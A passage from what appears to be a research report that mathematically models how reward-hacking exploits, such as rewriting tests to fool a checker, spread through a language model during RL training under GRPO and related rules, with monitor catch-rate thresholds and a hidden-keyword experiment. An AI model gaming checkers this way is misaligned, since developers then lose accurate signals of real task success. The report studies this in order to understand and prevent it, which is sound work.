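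When there are two behaviors and the reward gap between them is constant or depends only on their shares, both rules move the shares in the same direction and stop at the same points, but the softmax gradient moves them p(1 − p) times as fast. A proof that an exploit eventually takes over under one rule therefore also holds under the other, but the time to takeover has to be estimated separately for each.

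With three or more behaviors, changing the speed of one rule cannot turn it into the other. Both rules still raise average reward whenever the behaviors in use earn different fixed rewards, at a rate of Σ p_i(f_i − f̄)² under the replicator equation and Σ p_i²(f_i − f̄)² under the softmax gradient. But they can favor different behaviors while doing so, as in the example with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.

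## How group-normalized rewards change the curve

GRPO follows the ordinary softmax gradient but divides each answer's score by the spread of rewards in its group. If a behavior is rare and nothing else earns reward, that spread is small, so the division makes the updates larger. The behavior then takes over sooner than under the ordinary gradient, though its curve is still not logistic. The speedup depends on how often the competing behavior earns reward and how many answers are in each group.

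### GRPO's score

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G answers and gives answer i the score

A_i = (r_i − r̄)/σ

where r̄ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The rest of the update is REINFORCE, with this score in place of the advantage.

In a very large group, r̄ and σ match the mean and standard deviation of rewards under the policy. Suppose one behavior, with share p, always earns a reward of 1 and its rival always earns 0. The mean is then p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, writes the scores as √((1 − p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure. When p is 1%, these are +9.95 and −0.10. Without dividing by σ, they would be +0.99 and −0.01, so the division makes the updates about ten times larger. When p is 50%, it only doubles them.

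For any reward gap s, the average scores of the two behaviors differ by s/σ instead of s. The ordinary gradient's rate of s·p(1 − p) therefore becomes

dz/dt = s·p(1 − p)/σ(p)

If one behavior always earns the reward and the other never does, this simplifies to

dz/dt = √(p(1 − p))

dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

Rad and colleagues derive the same equation for a perfect checker and solve it. The solution is simplest in terms of

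φ(p) = (2p − 1)/√(p(1 − p))

which rises at a constant rate of 1/2. Solving for the share gives

p(t) = 1/2 + x/(2√(4 + x²)), with x = φ(p0) + t/2

The midpoint is where x reaches zero:

t50 = 2(1 − 2p0)/√(p0(1 − p0)) ≈ 2/√p0 for small p0

A behavior that starts one tenth as common therefore takes about 3.2 times as long to reach a probability of one half, compared with ten times as long under the ordinary gradient.

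GRPO implementations usually also clip the update when the policy has moved too far from the one that produced the answers. Rad and colleagues show that clipping does not change the leading term when steps are small.

### Four rules and four curves

The choice of gradient and the division by σ are independent, so there are four combinations. In each of them, dp/dt is a power of p(1 − p) if one behavior always earns the reward and the other never does. The exponents are:

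| | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards not divided by σ | 1 | 2 |
| Rewards divided by σ | 1/2 | 3/2 |

Only an exponent of 1 gives a logistic curve. All four curves are S-shaped and symmetric, but their proportions differ:

| Exponent | Midpoint from 1% | Midpoint from 0.1% | Time from 10% to 90% | Time from 1% to 50% ÷ time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.74 |
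| 1 (logistic) | 4.6 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.05 |
| 3/2 (GRPO, very large groups) | 19.7 | 63.2 | 10.7 | 1.85 |
| 2 (ordinary gradient) | 108 | 1,013 | 26.6 | 4.07 |

The ratio in the last column can be used as a test that needs only a measured curve, because the learning rate and the unit of time cancel. The test is this report's own calculation. The curve has to start at 1% or lower, and the share has to be measured accurately enough to show when the behavior reached 1%. Smaller groups and rewards for the rival also change the ratio, as shown below.

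With an exponent of 1/2, the log-odds rise fastest when the behavior is rare, and the share goes from 1% to 100% in a finite time of 2.9. Rad and colleagues come close to this case when they feed GRPO's scores into multiplicative weights and describe the small-step limit as replicator dynamics. That description is accurate at any moment, but the scores change with the share. With two behaviors and a perfect checker, dz/dt is 1/√(p(1 − p)) instead of a constant, so the curve is not logistic.

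Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that, with very large groups, dividing by σ makes GRPO ordinary gradient ascent on 2·arcsin√p instead of on the success probability p. Dividing by the variance σ² would make the objective the log-odds. Its slope with respect to z is 1, so even the ordinary gradient would produce a logistic curve.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to plain p, since all of them are highest when every answer is correct. For a single prompt, the choice affects only the path to that maximum and how long it takes to get there.

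### When the rival also earns reward

In the running example, honest attempts pass half the time. The pass rate over all answers is 0.5 + 0.5p, so the standard deviation is σ = 0.5·√(1 − p²). It starts at almost exactly 0.5 and hardly changes while the exploit is rare. The equation becomes

dz/dt = p·√((1 − p)/(1 + p))

For small p this is close to p, so the share grows at about p², as it does under the ordinary gradient. GRPO only doubles the speed, because it divides by 0.5.

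With a learning rate of 0.2, the exploit reaches one half at these steps (the calculation is this report's own):

| Starting share | Ordinary gradient | GRPO | GRPO if honest attempts never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,082 | 538 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 10,128 | 5,061 | 316 |

When honest attempts pass half the time instead of never, the exploit's reward gap is halved, but its takeover takes more than five times as long. Nearly all the variation in reward then comes from the honest attempts, so a rare exploit no longer gets the large score it would get as the only success in its group.

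Near the finish, however, σ shrinks toward zero as honest attempts become rare, and the exponent returns to 3/2. The slow start and faster finish together raise the ratio in the test above to 5.1, higher than for any of the four pure curves. A ratio of 1.85 therefore indicates GRPO only when the rival earns almost nothing.

### Small groups and rare behaviors

The equations so far assume very large groups, but training programs commonly sample 8 or 16 answers per prompt. A rare behavior is then missing from most groups. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every score is zero and the group contributes nothing.

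Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what a finite group does. With two behaviors and a single parameter z, a group with k successes moves z by √(k(G − k))/G. Averaging over all possible k gives the exact expected update:

dz/dt = (1/G)·Σ_k C(G,k)·p^k(1 − p)^(G−k)·√(k(G − k))

where C(G,k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of G.

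If p is far below 1/G, nearly all the groups that contribute have exactly one success. The chance of such a group is about Gp, and it moves z by √(G − 1)/G. Multiplying the two gives

dz/dt ≈ p·√(G − 1)

This limit follows directly from Bay and Yearick's sum, though the derivation here is the report's own. It changes the start of the curve, where the share p now grows at √(G − 1)·p². The exponent is 2 until p reaches roughly 1/G and approaches 3/2 above that. Larger groups speed up this early phase and end it sooner.

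Integrating the exact sum gives these values for a behavior that is the only one to earn reward:

| Group size | Midpoint from 1% | Midpoint from 0.1% | Time from 1% to 50% ÷ time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 108 | 1,013 | 4.07 |
| 4 | 63 | 586 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 44 | 387 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 33 | 268 | 2.9 |
| 64 | 23 | 142 | 2.1 |
| Very large | 20 | 63 | 1.85 |

With groups of two, GRPO follows exactly the same expected curve as the ordinary gradient. A pair of answers with different rewards always has a standard deviation of one half, so dividing by it has the same effect however rare the behavior is.

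The exact constant depends on how the program computes the standard deviation. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), GRPO uses the unbiased version, which divides the sum of squares by G − 1 instead of G. The early rate is then p(G − 1)/√G, about 6% lower for groups of eight.

Individual updates also vary widely around the expected update. At a share of 0.1%, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no success. When one does appear, the whole push toward success comes from a single answer. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that this makes the update noisy, because there are no other successes to average over. If that answer has peculiarities unrelated to its success, GRPO reinforces them too.

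A behavior may also be too rare to appear at all. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) reports GRPO runs on a task where a model must find a passcode made of colors. With one passcode, the model started at a 60% success rate and reached 100% within eight updates. With another, no group of 256 answers contained a success, and the success rate stayed at zero.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all rewards are equal and samples replacements. If it resamples the same prompt until it gets a group with mixed rewards, a rare behavior appears once in nearly every group it keeps, and dz/dt is about √(G − 1)/G, which does not depend on p. For groups of eight, this rate rises only from 0.33 when the behavior is rare to 0.47 at the midpoint, so the curve is close to logistic when plotted against updates. (This is again the report's own derivation.) The extra sampling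 offsets the gain, because at a share of 0.1% it takes about 1,000 answers to find each mixed group.

Bay and Yearick simulated these rules on 6,000 prompts, each with its own logit and with starting success rates taken from a real collection of mathematics problems. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the hardest quarter of the prompts averaged a 99% success rate under GRPO and 88% under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by σ. DAPO was fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Part of GRPO's lead over Dr. GRPO comes from larger steps, because σ is at most one half and dividing by it at least doubles every update.

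### Does group size matter?

Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, argue that the average training curve does not depend on group size, to a first approximation. In their model, a group's update is the true gradient plus random noise, and a larger group only reduces the noise. They trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems with groups of 4 and 16. Both group sizes gave about the same final reward and general curve shape, and results varied less between runs with the larger groups.

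This is compatible with the table, in which going from groups of 4 to groups of 16 roughly halves the wait from 1%, because the two results apply to different parts of the curve. Ghosh and colleagues derive theirs close to the final plateau and treat the spread of rewards within a group as a constant. Early in their runs, almost every group contained both right and wrong answers, so success was not rare. At a success rate of 50%, the exact sum makes learning only 20% faster with groups of 16 than with groups of 4, a difference that two runs per setting could easily miss. At a success rate of 1%, the larger groups make learning more than twice as fast.

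Group size also matters less when the rival behavior earns rewards. Davis and Recht show that the expected update is the slope of the pass rate times a factor that depends only on the pass rate and the group size. In the running example, about half of all answers pass from the start, so moving from groups of 4 to groups of 16 speeds up the exploit's growth by only 20%, even when its share is tiny.

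If the program does not divide by σ and compares each answer with the mean of the others, the expected update is the same for every group size. The invariance is then exact. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, study this version with a fixed number of answers per update, so that larger groups mean fewer prompts. The group size with the least noisy gradient is

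G* = 1 + √(c3/c1)

where c1 measures how much the gradient differs between prompts and c3 measures a part of the sampling noise within prompts that larger groups reduce. This formula finds the least noisy estimate of a fixed gradient. With the division by σ, group size also changes the expected update, which the formula leaves out. (In experiments on 7-billion-parameter models, *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger groups learned more from the same number of distinct problems.)

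### Imperfect checkers

Rad and colleagues developed their model to study checkers that make mistakes. Let the two behaviors be correct and incorrect answers. The reward gap is then Youden's index, a measure of the accuracy of a diagnostic test:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that guesses at random has J = 0. The equation for GRPO becomes

dz/dt = J·p(1 − p)/σ(p)

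where p is the share of correct answers. Since σ is positive, the sign of J alone decides whether correct answers spread or disappear. At J = 0 the expected update is zero. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate": as long as J is positive, errors slow learning down but do not change where it ends.

Their experiment with corrupted verdicts, described earlier, tested this. They flipped verdicts at random, used groups of eight, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps on 10,239 Python problems. The 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems before training.

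The last column of the table gives this report's own rough prediction. It treats validation accuracy as a single share p, sets the time scale from the noise-free run, and applies the finite-group formula to the other runs.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Accuracy after training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | (sets the time scale) |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | 17.1% |
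| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | 14.9% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | 14.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | 12.8% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% | 12.3% |

For J of zero or more, this crude calculation puts the results in the right order and is within 1.5 percentage points of each. For J = −0.1, it correctly predicts a fall in accuracy but greatly underestimates its size. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model may have begun to write answers so long that the program cut them off and gave them no reward, which would lower J further. But even a checker that always gave the wrong verdict would lower accuracy only to about 9% in this calculation. If the calculation is even roughly right, a lower J cannot explain the whole collapse, so something outside the two-behavior model probably contributed.

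The two runs with J = 0.3 show that the type of error matters, since the run with false negatives did better. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to their results for late training, but those results predict the opposite. If the checker sometimes rejects correct answers, the share of incorrect answers eventually shrinks as 1/t. If it never does, σ goes to zero along with the incorrect answers, and their share shrinks faster, as 1/t².

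The early part of the curve puts the two checkers in the right order. When 12.8% of answers are correct, the checker with false negatives passes 4% of all answers, while the one with false positives passes 74%. The standard deviations of their rewards are 0.19 and 0.44, so GRPO magnifies the same gap more for the checker with false negatives. With very large groups, learning would start 2.3 times as fast with that checker as with the other, and with groups of eight it starts about 1.25 times as fast.

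Because of the same dependence on σ, the paper's rule of thumb that a checker with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps can be far off. If 1% of answers are correct and the checker misjudges 25% of correct answers and 25% of incorrect ones, large-group GRPO starts almost nine times as slowly as with a perfect checker. This is because false positives supply most of the variation in reward, as honest attempts do in the running example.

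Random verdict flips are also less harmful than many real errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the prediction with naturally occurring false positives, from test suites too weak to catch some bugs. J was positive, so incorrect solutions should not have spread, and they didn't in any of the three families of runs. But their share fell in only one family, while the model predicts an eventual decline in all three. Close to half of the wrongly granted reward went to solutions with real bugs, mostly on a predictable subset of tasks.

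Studies of mislabeled data disagree about how much error is tolerable. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses at 20–30% noise and no safe threshold. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that performance with up to 30% wrong labels stayed close to performance with clean labels in most settings, though this varied by model.

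In the second study, the researchers created wrong labels by replacing the correct answer with the language model's most common mistake. On these problems the checker always rewards that mistake and never the correct answer, so J is −1 for that pair of answers, even if J is positive on average over the data set. The mathematical model therefore predicts learning on most problems and unlearning on the rest. As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes, GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

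### Two other models of GRPO training

Mroueh's model concerns where training ends up. It assumes that each round of training fully maximizes the expected GRPO score minus a KL penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original reference model. The success probability after round n then satisfies

z_n = z_ref + 1/(β·σ(p_{n−1}))

where z_ref is the log-odds of success under the reference model. (A small constant inside σ keeps it above zero.) Because every round starts again from z_ref, gains do not accumulate as they do with multiplicative weights.

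Mroueh proves that every resting point of this recursion has a higher success probability than the reference model. The share can oscillate before it settles. With a reference share of 1% and β = 5, it jumps to 7%, drops to about 2%, rises to about 4% and settles near 3%. There is no slow start, because σ is small when successes are rare, which gives them the largest boost in the first round.

In Mroueh's experiment, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters improved from 21% to 37.5% on grade-school math problems after one pass through the training set. Success rates rose quickly to 100% on some problems, oscillated on others, and barely changed on problems the model had never solved.

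The experiment used β = 0.1. Since σ is at most one half, the recursion then raises the log-odds by at least 20 in the first round, enough to take a success rate of 1% to nearly 100%. Actual training took ten gradient steps per batch, and the average change was far smaller. The recursion can therefore indicate whether a success rate will rise or fall, but not how quickly.

Ghosh and colleagues do model the timing. They treat the distance between the current reward and its final level as a weight on a spring with friction. The optimizer's momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, gives the weight its inertia. The KL penalty helps to set the stiffness of the spring, and using answers from an outdated policy reduces the friction. The curve that they fit to training runs is

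R(t) = R_∞ − (R_∞ − R_0)(1 + ωt)·exp(−ωt)

where R_0 is the initial reward, R_∞ the final reward and ω sets the speed. It starts flat, is steepest at t = 1/ω and then levels off. Across the three models and both group sizes, it fitted the training rewards with an R² of at least 0.91, meaning that it accounted for at least 91% of the variance.

The fit is good, but a flexible S-shaped curve with three free parameters would often fit well, so this is weak evidence about what causes the slow start. In the spring model the cause is momentum, while in the equation for p it is the factor p(1 − p). With a momentum setting of 0.9, a common choice, Ghosh and colleagues' formulas give an inertial phase of about ten steps if the policy is up to date, so momentum alone could not hold a behavior near 1% for hundreds of steps.

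The two explanations also predict different effects of rarity. In the spring model, the steepest point comes at time 1/ω, after 26% of the total rise, wherever the reward starts. In the two-behavior model with a perfect checker, it comes when the better-rewarded behavior reaches a 50% share, which takes longer if that behavior starts rarer. Ghosh and colleagues present their equation as a description of the approach to the plateau, and separate evidence supports it there. In a simulated choice among eight answers, refreshing the policy less often produced overshooting and then oscillation, roughly where the model predicted.

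## From a single choice to a language model trained on many prompts

A language model makes thousands of different choices with one set of weights, and its skill at each of them changes during training. The argument that an exploit must spread along a logistic curve leaves this out. It has four premises:

1. Every answer is either an exploit or an honest attempt, and all answers of one kind have the same expected reward.
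2. Each update changes the shares as the replicator equation does.
3. A single log-odds value describes the model on every prompt.
4. The reward gap stays the same throughout training.

If all four hold, the log-odds rise at a constant rate and the curve is logistic. In practice, each fails to some degree. The curve usually still looks like an S, but its midpoint can move by a factor of ten or more, and some failures make the curve lopsided or put a plateau in the middle.

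### Two behaviors and one update rule

Whether "exploit" is a single behavior depends on what training reinforces. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that a better language for describing models might be one that matches the training dynamics. Betley proposes the cognitive pattern as the unit, meaning a computation inside the model that influences its actions. By that standard, "rewrites the tests" is a good category if reinforcing one instance makes other instances more likely. If the rewriting comes from a broader pattern, such as looking for whatever the checker will accept, rewarding it also makes other exploits more likely, and a count of rewritten test files misses part of the growth in exploits.

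Unequal rewards within a category, whether among the exploit's rivals or among its own variants, bend the curve as well.

The most common algorithms don't follow the update rule that the logistic curve assumes, in which the log-odds rise at a constant rate s. Under the ordinary softmax gradient, they rise at s·p(1 − p), and the rate under GRPO has different exponents. These rules favor behaviors that are already common, so the model's state before reinforcement learning matters more than the logistic curve implies. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies this dependence on the starting point and calls it "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

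### What sets the reward gap

When a checker only passes or fails answers, the reward gap is the exploit's success rate minus the honest pass rate. An exploit can fail, for example because the model edits the wrong file. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time and starts at 1% of answers, with the running example's learning rate of 0.2:

| Honest pass rate | Reward gap | Midpoint, replicator equation | Midpoint, ordinary gradient |
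|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6 | step 38 | step 902 |
| 70% | 0.2 | step 115 | step 2,705 |
| 95% | −0.05 | never | never |

The exploit takes three times as long to reach the midpoint at a pass rate of 70% as at 30%, because the reward gap is a third as large. This ratio is the same under both rules. On tasks that the model solves 95% of the time, the exploit earns less than honest work, so training suppresses it there, even though the same exploit can spread on harder tasks.

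The gap also determines what share of successful exploits a monitor has to catch. If it catches a fraction c of them and gives them no reward, the exploit earns 0.9 × (1 − c). Where honest attempts pass 70% of the time, catching 23% of exploits is enough to make the gap negative. Where they pass 30% of the time, the monitor has to catch more than two thirds.

### Changes in skill

Rad and colleagues note that a checker's error rates may drift as the policy and the source of its rewards change together. When the rates drift, their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment. The gap between an exploit and honest work can also drift simply because the model gets better at both.

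Suppose the honest pass rate climbs steadily from 30% to 70% over the first 100 steps, while the exploit keeps succeeding 90% of the time. The gap between their success rates shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2. Under the replicator equation, this moves the midpoint only from step 38 to step 45, because the exploit has gained most of the log-odds it needs before the honest pass rate improves much. Under the ordinary gradient, the midpoint moves from step 902 to about step 2,604. Learning is slow enough there that the exploit is still rare when the honest pass rate reaches 70%, so it has to gain nearly all of the log-odds it needs with the smaller gap.

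A shrinking gap also makes the curve asymmetric. In the replicator version of this example, the exploit takes 24 steps to go from 10% to 50% and 31 steps to go from 50% to 90%, whereas on a logistic curve these times are equal.

The gap widens if the model gets better at carrying out the exploit. Suppose honest attempts always pass 30% of the time, and the exploit's success rate climbs from 20% to 90% over the first 50 steps. At first the exploit earns less than honest attempts and its share slips from 1% to 0.93%, so someone who measured the gap at the start would predict that the exploit would disappear. Its share starts to grow after step 7 and reaches one half at about step 67 under the replicator equation.

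Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, extends this to a general picture of training, in which a model gets better at highly rewarded behaviors and these behaviors reinforce the motivation behind them. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, an essay that models how training selects among ways of reasoning, calls the capacity for such improvement "learnability". The commenter suggests that reasoning explicitly about reward might be ineffective at first but lead a model to try more effective strategies.

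Practice probably narrows the reward gap between the exploit and honest attempts at first and widens it later, though this is an inference. In a batch of 256 answers with a 1% exploit share, the model makes about 253 honest attempts and two or three exploits, so early practice mostly improves its honest attempts. Once the exploit dominates, honest attempts are too rare to improve much, and the model mostly practices the exploit. The exploit's share would then stay nearly flat for longer and rise more sharply than a logistic curve with the same midpoint.

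### Averaging over prompts

A training log usually records the fraction of all sampled answers that are exploits at each step. This fraction is an average over prompts, and it generally does not follow a logistic curve even if the share of exploits on each prompt does.

The exploit's log-odds could rise by 0.1 per step in each of two equal groups of prompts, with the midpoint at step 50 in one group and step 150 in the other.

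| Step | Early group | Late group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.6% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| 50 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| 75 | 92.4% | 0.1% | 46.2% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 50.0% |
| 125 | 99.9% | 7.6% | 53.8% |
| 150 | 100.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 175 | 100.0% | 92.4% | 96.2% |

The average stalls at about 50%. At step 100 it rises by less than 0.07 percentage points per step, compared with 1.25 points at steps 50 and 150. The average takes 128 steps to rise from 10% to 90%, although each group takes only 44.

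A plateau like this makes the time of takeover hard to define. Deng and colleagues use the first step at which at least half the sampled answers are hacks. If each batch contains 16 randomly chosen prompts, nearly a quarter of batches will have ten or more from the early group. The measured rate would therefore usually reach one half by about step 70, about 30 steps before the average over all prompts does.

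When starting shares vary continuously across prompts, the average share has no plateau, but a forecast based on it can still get the timing wrong. Suppose the exploit starts at 1% on a typical prompt, and the starting log-odds are normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of 2. The average starting share is then 4.4%, mostly because of a few prompts on which the exploit is already common. A logistic forecast from that average reaches one half at step 31, but the actual average gets there at step 46. The actual average also takes nearly 70 steps to climb from 10% to 90%, compared with 44 in the forecast. Lahkar and Seymour described the same effect in groups of learners, where the variation is across people rather than prompts.

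When the reward gap differs between prompts, the curve can level off below 100%. If honest work earns more reward than the exploit on 30% of the prompts, and learning on one prompt doesn't affect the others, the average probability of the exploit levels off at 70%.

### Shared weights

Prompts affect one another during training because an update made on one prompt changes weights the model uses on all of them. Puria expects a model's inclination to use a behavior and its skill at that behavior to carry over more between domains that are similar. Deng and colleagues also reject a single log-odds value for the whole model, and their simulator instead gives each prompt its own probabilities and lets outcomes on one prompt change behavior on others.

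Suppose a training set has 1,000 prompts and each step uses 50 of them, so each prompt is visited once every 20 steps. The exploit starts with a 1% share on every prompt, and each visit raises its log-odds on that prompt by 0.1. With no sharing between prompts, a prompt needs 46 visits to reach the midpoint, which takes about 919 steps. With full sharing, every step raises the log-odds on all 1,000 prompts by 0.1, and they reach the midpoint at step 46.

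With partial sharing, learning is closer in speed to the fast extreme than one might expect. If a fraction κ of each batch's average push carries over to the other prompts, the log-odds on a typical prompt rise by 0.1 × [κ + (1 − κ)/20] per step.

| Fraction carried over (κ) | Midpoint |
|---|---|
| 0 | step 919 |
| 10% | step 317 |
| 50% | step 88 |
| 100% | step 46 |

A carryover of only 10% removes about two thirds of the wait, because a prompt receives the carryover at every step but its own push only once every 20 steps. These figures assume that an unshared prompt receives a full-size push on its turn. Many programs average the gradient over the batch, which would cut that push to a fiftieth and make the unshared takeover 1,000 times slower than the shared one instead of 20 times slower.

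Whether sharing also brings the midpoints of different prompts together depends on the learning rule. Under the replicator equation, the two groups with midpoints at steps 50 and 150 stay 100 steps apart even with sharing, because their log-odds already rise at the same rate.

Under the ordinary gradient, sharing updates between the groups makes the late group reach its midpoint much sooner. The early group starts with an exploit share of 0.7% and the late group with about three in ten million. Suppose each batch draws equally on both groups, and the reward gap times the learning rate is again 0.1. If each group has its own log-odds, the early group reaches its midpoint after about 3,200 steps and the late group after about 65 million. If they share every update, the early group still takes about 3,200 steps, but the late group needs only about 8,200, because exploits sampled on the early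 prompts also raise the late group's log-odds. Without those updates, the late group would have to rely on exploits sampled on its own prompts, which are extremely rare at first.

Sharing can also spread an exploit to prompts where it earns less than honest work. Suppose the exploit succeeds 90% of the time on every prompt, while honest attempts pass 30% of the time on half the prompts (the hard ones) and 95% on the other half (the easy ones). With no sharing, the exploit takes over the hard prompts and disappears from the easy ones. With full sharing, the replicator equation depends on the average gap, (0.6 − 0.05)/2 = 0.275, and an exploit that starts at 1% on all the prompts passes 50% on all of them at about step 84. A model that could distinguish the two kinds of prompt would eventually correct this on the easy ones, but perhaps only after the takeover.

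### Learning rates and optimizers

When updates are small, the learning rate only rescales time. Doubling it halves the number of steps needed to reach each point on the expected curve without changing the curve's shape. Sampling noise doesn't rescale the same way, because fewer steps also mean fewer samples.

When the learning rate varies over a run, progress depends on the sum of the learning rates so far instead of the number of steps. If the rate rises steadily from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps, a common kind of warm-up, the takeover comes ten steps later. If the rate starts at 0.2 and falls in a straight line to zero at step 100, the running example's midpoint moves from step 46 to step 72. If it reaches zero at step 80 instead, the exploit stops at 36% and never becomes the majority. The curve flattens at the end of such a run because the learning rate is approaching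 zero, so the flattening should not be read as the top of the S-curve.

The optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, can also alter the curve's shape. Momentum, which averages each gradient with earlier ones, adds only a short delay. Deng and colleagues' simulator includes the learning-rate schedule and a smoothing term like momentum.

Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each parameter's smoothed gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient, so parameters with small gradients still move by steps of ordinary size. The effect of this on a takeover is inferred from the formula, not from measurements.

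In the simplest case, z is the only parameter and there is no sampling noise. The ordinary gradient, s·p(1 − p), is tiny while the exploit is rare, but Adam divides it by approximately its own size. The log-odds then rise by about one learning rate per step, so p follows a logistic curve. The curve's slope is nearly the same for a reward gap of 0.1 as for a gap of 0.5, so it would be hard to estimate the gap from the slope.

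Sampling noise weakens the effect, because noise enlarges the running average in the denominator. For the running example with 256 answers per batch, the average step is about this fraction of the full learning rate:

| Exploit's share | Average step under Adam |
|---|---|
| 1% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 45% |
| 0.01% | 16% |

From the top row to the bottom, the ordinary gradient falls by a factor of 100 and Adam's average step by a factor of about five. For very rare behaviors, Adam's average step is proportional to the square root of the behavior's share, as is GRPO's update in very large groups.

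Language models have no single weight for the exploit. Each weight receives gradients from every answer in the batch, and most of them may come from honest problem-solving. If they do, Adam divides the exploit's small contribution by a number that depends little on the exploit, so the slow start remains. A real run could fall anywhere between these cases, so a roughly logistic curve under Adam is weak evidence that the underlying algorithm follows the replicator equation.

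### Trait Selection Decomposition

Some properties of a model's answers, such as a habit of mentioning the checker, can appear in both exploits and honest attempts, so they are not behaviors that compete for reward. Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition, published by Teun van der Weij and colleagues on December 3, 2026, is a formal framework that quantifies the training pressures that make such traits more or less common. The researchers want it to provide a shared basis for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, and to help developers address the causes of misaligned traits directly. They checked the framework on several training pipelines and models.

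The replicator equation leads to a simple decomposition with the same aim. Let x_a be 1 if answer a has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let P be the trait's overall share. As for any class of behaviors, adding up the replicator equation over the answers that have the trait gives

dP/dt = Σ_a p_a(f_a − f̄)·x_a = Cov(f, x) = P(f_T − f̄)

where f_T is the average reward of answers with the trait. A trait's share times its reward above the average is thus the covariance between having the trait and earning reward. The covariance doesn't require the trait to cause the reward.

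Suppose the model mentions the checker in 80% of exploits and 5% of honest attempts, and the mention has no effect on the score. When exploits make up 1% of answers, 5.8% of all answers mention the checker. This rises to 42.5% when exploits make up half of answers, and to 80% when every answer is an exploit. The share of answers that mention the checker therefore follows the exploit's S-curve.

The covariance is the selection term of Price's equation, a general accounting rule for evolutionary change. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), a study of cultural evolution, writes the rule as

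Δx̄ = Cov(w, x) + ⟨w·Δx⟩

where w is fitness relative to the population's average. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the trait itself as it passes on. In a language model, a comparable change would occur if honest attempts also began to mention the checker because reinforcing exploits had altered shared weights. If the rate among honest attempts rose from 5% to 15% by the time exploits reached 50%, the overall rate would be 47.5% instead of 42.5%.

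The same study splits selection into a part between groups and a part within them. For training, the natural groups are prompts, and only the part within them should count when the algorithm compares each answer with others to the same prompt. Suppose all answers pass 90% of the time on easy prompts and 10% on hard ones, and a trait appears in 20% of the answers to easy prompts and 2% of the answers to hard ones. Answers with the trait average a reward of 0.83, against 0.5 for all answers. A researcher who pooled the answers would therefore measure selection for the trait, but training doesn't select for it, because the trait makes no difference to the reward on any single prompt.

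The variety of training tasks may also affect which traits spread. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking (reasoning explicitly about how to earn reward) more likely to emerge. In this model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse the training must be for it to dominate. A log-log plot of the required diversity against the initial frequency of reward-seeking is approximately a straight line.

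Shared weights may explain this. Suppose training rotates through m environments. Each has its own trick, which starts with a probability of 1% there and works nowhere else. A general strategy starts at 0.01% in every environment and earns the same reward as the tricks. Training reinforces each trick only once every m steps, when its environment comes up, but reinforces the general strategy at every step.

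How much variety the general strategy needs depends on the learning rule. If each update adds a behavior's advantage to its logit, as in the replicator equation, the general strategy gains m times as much log-odds as any one trick. It has to make up a factor of 100, or 4.6 in log-odds, before the tricks have themselves gained about 4.6 and taken over. Three environments are enough. Under the ordinary gradient, the general strategy's pushes are also smaller in proportion to its share, and it wins only if m exceeds roughly the ratio of the starting shares, which is 100. That boundary, too, is a straight line on logarithmic scales. (Both thresholds are rough derivations that ignore sampling noise.)

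The comment on *Physics of RL* adds the condition that updates must transfer between environments. If the model has to learn the general strategy separately in each one, the strategy, like the tricks, gains only once in m steps, and more variety gives it no advantage over them.

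## Measured takeovers of rewarded behaviors in language models

The learning rules differ most in their predictions of how long a rare behavior takes to become common. One way to test them is to reward several behaviors that start at different frequencies and time each takeover. In May 2026 Prime Intellect published such an experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

### Hidden keywords

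The model wrote stories about an ancient forest. Its reward included a secret bonus for using a particular word, which the prompt never mentioned. Each run rewarded a different word. A story either contains the word or doesn't, so nobody had to judge what counted as a hack. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128.

| Rewarded word | Share before training | Step at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
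| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
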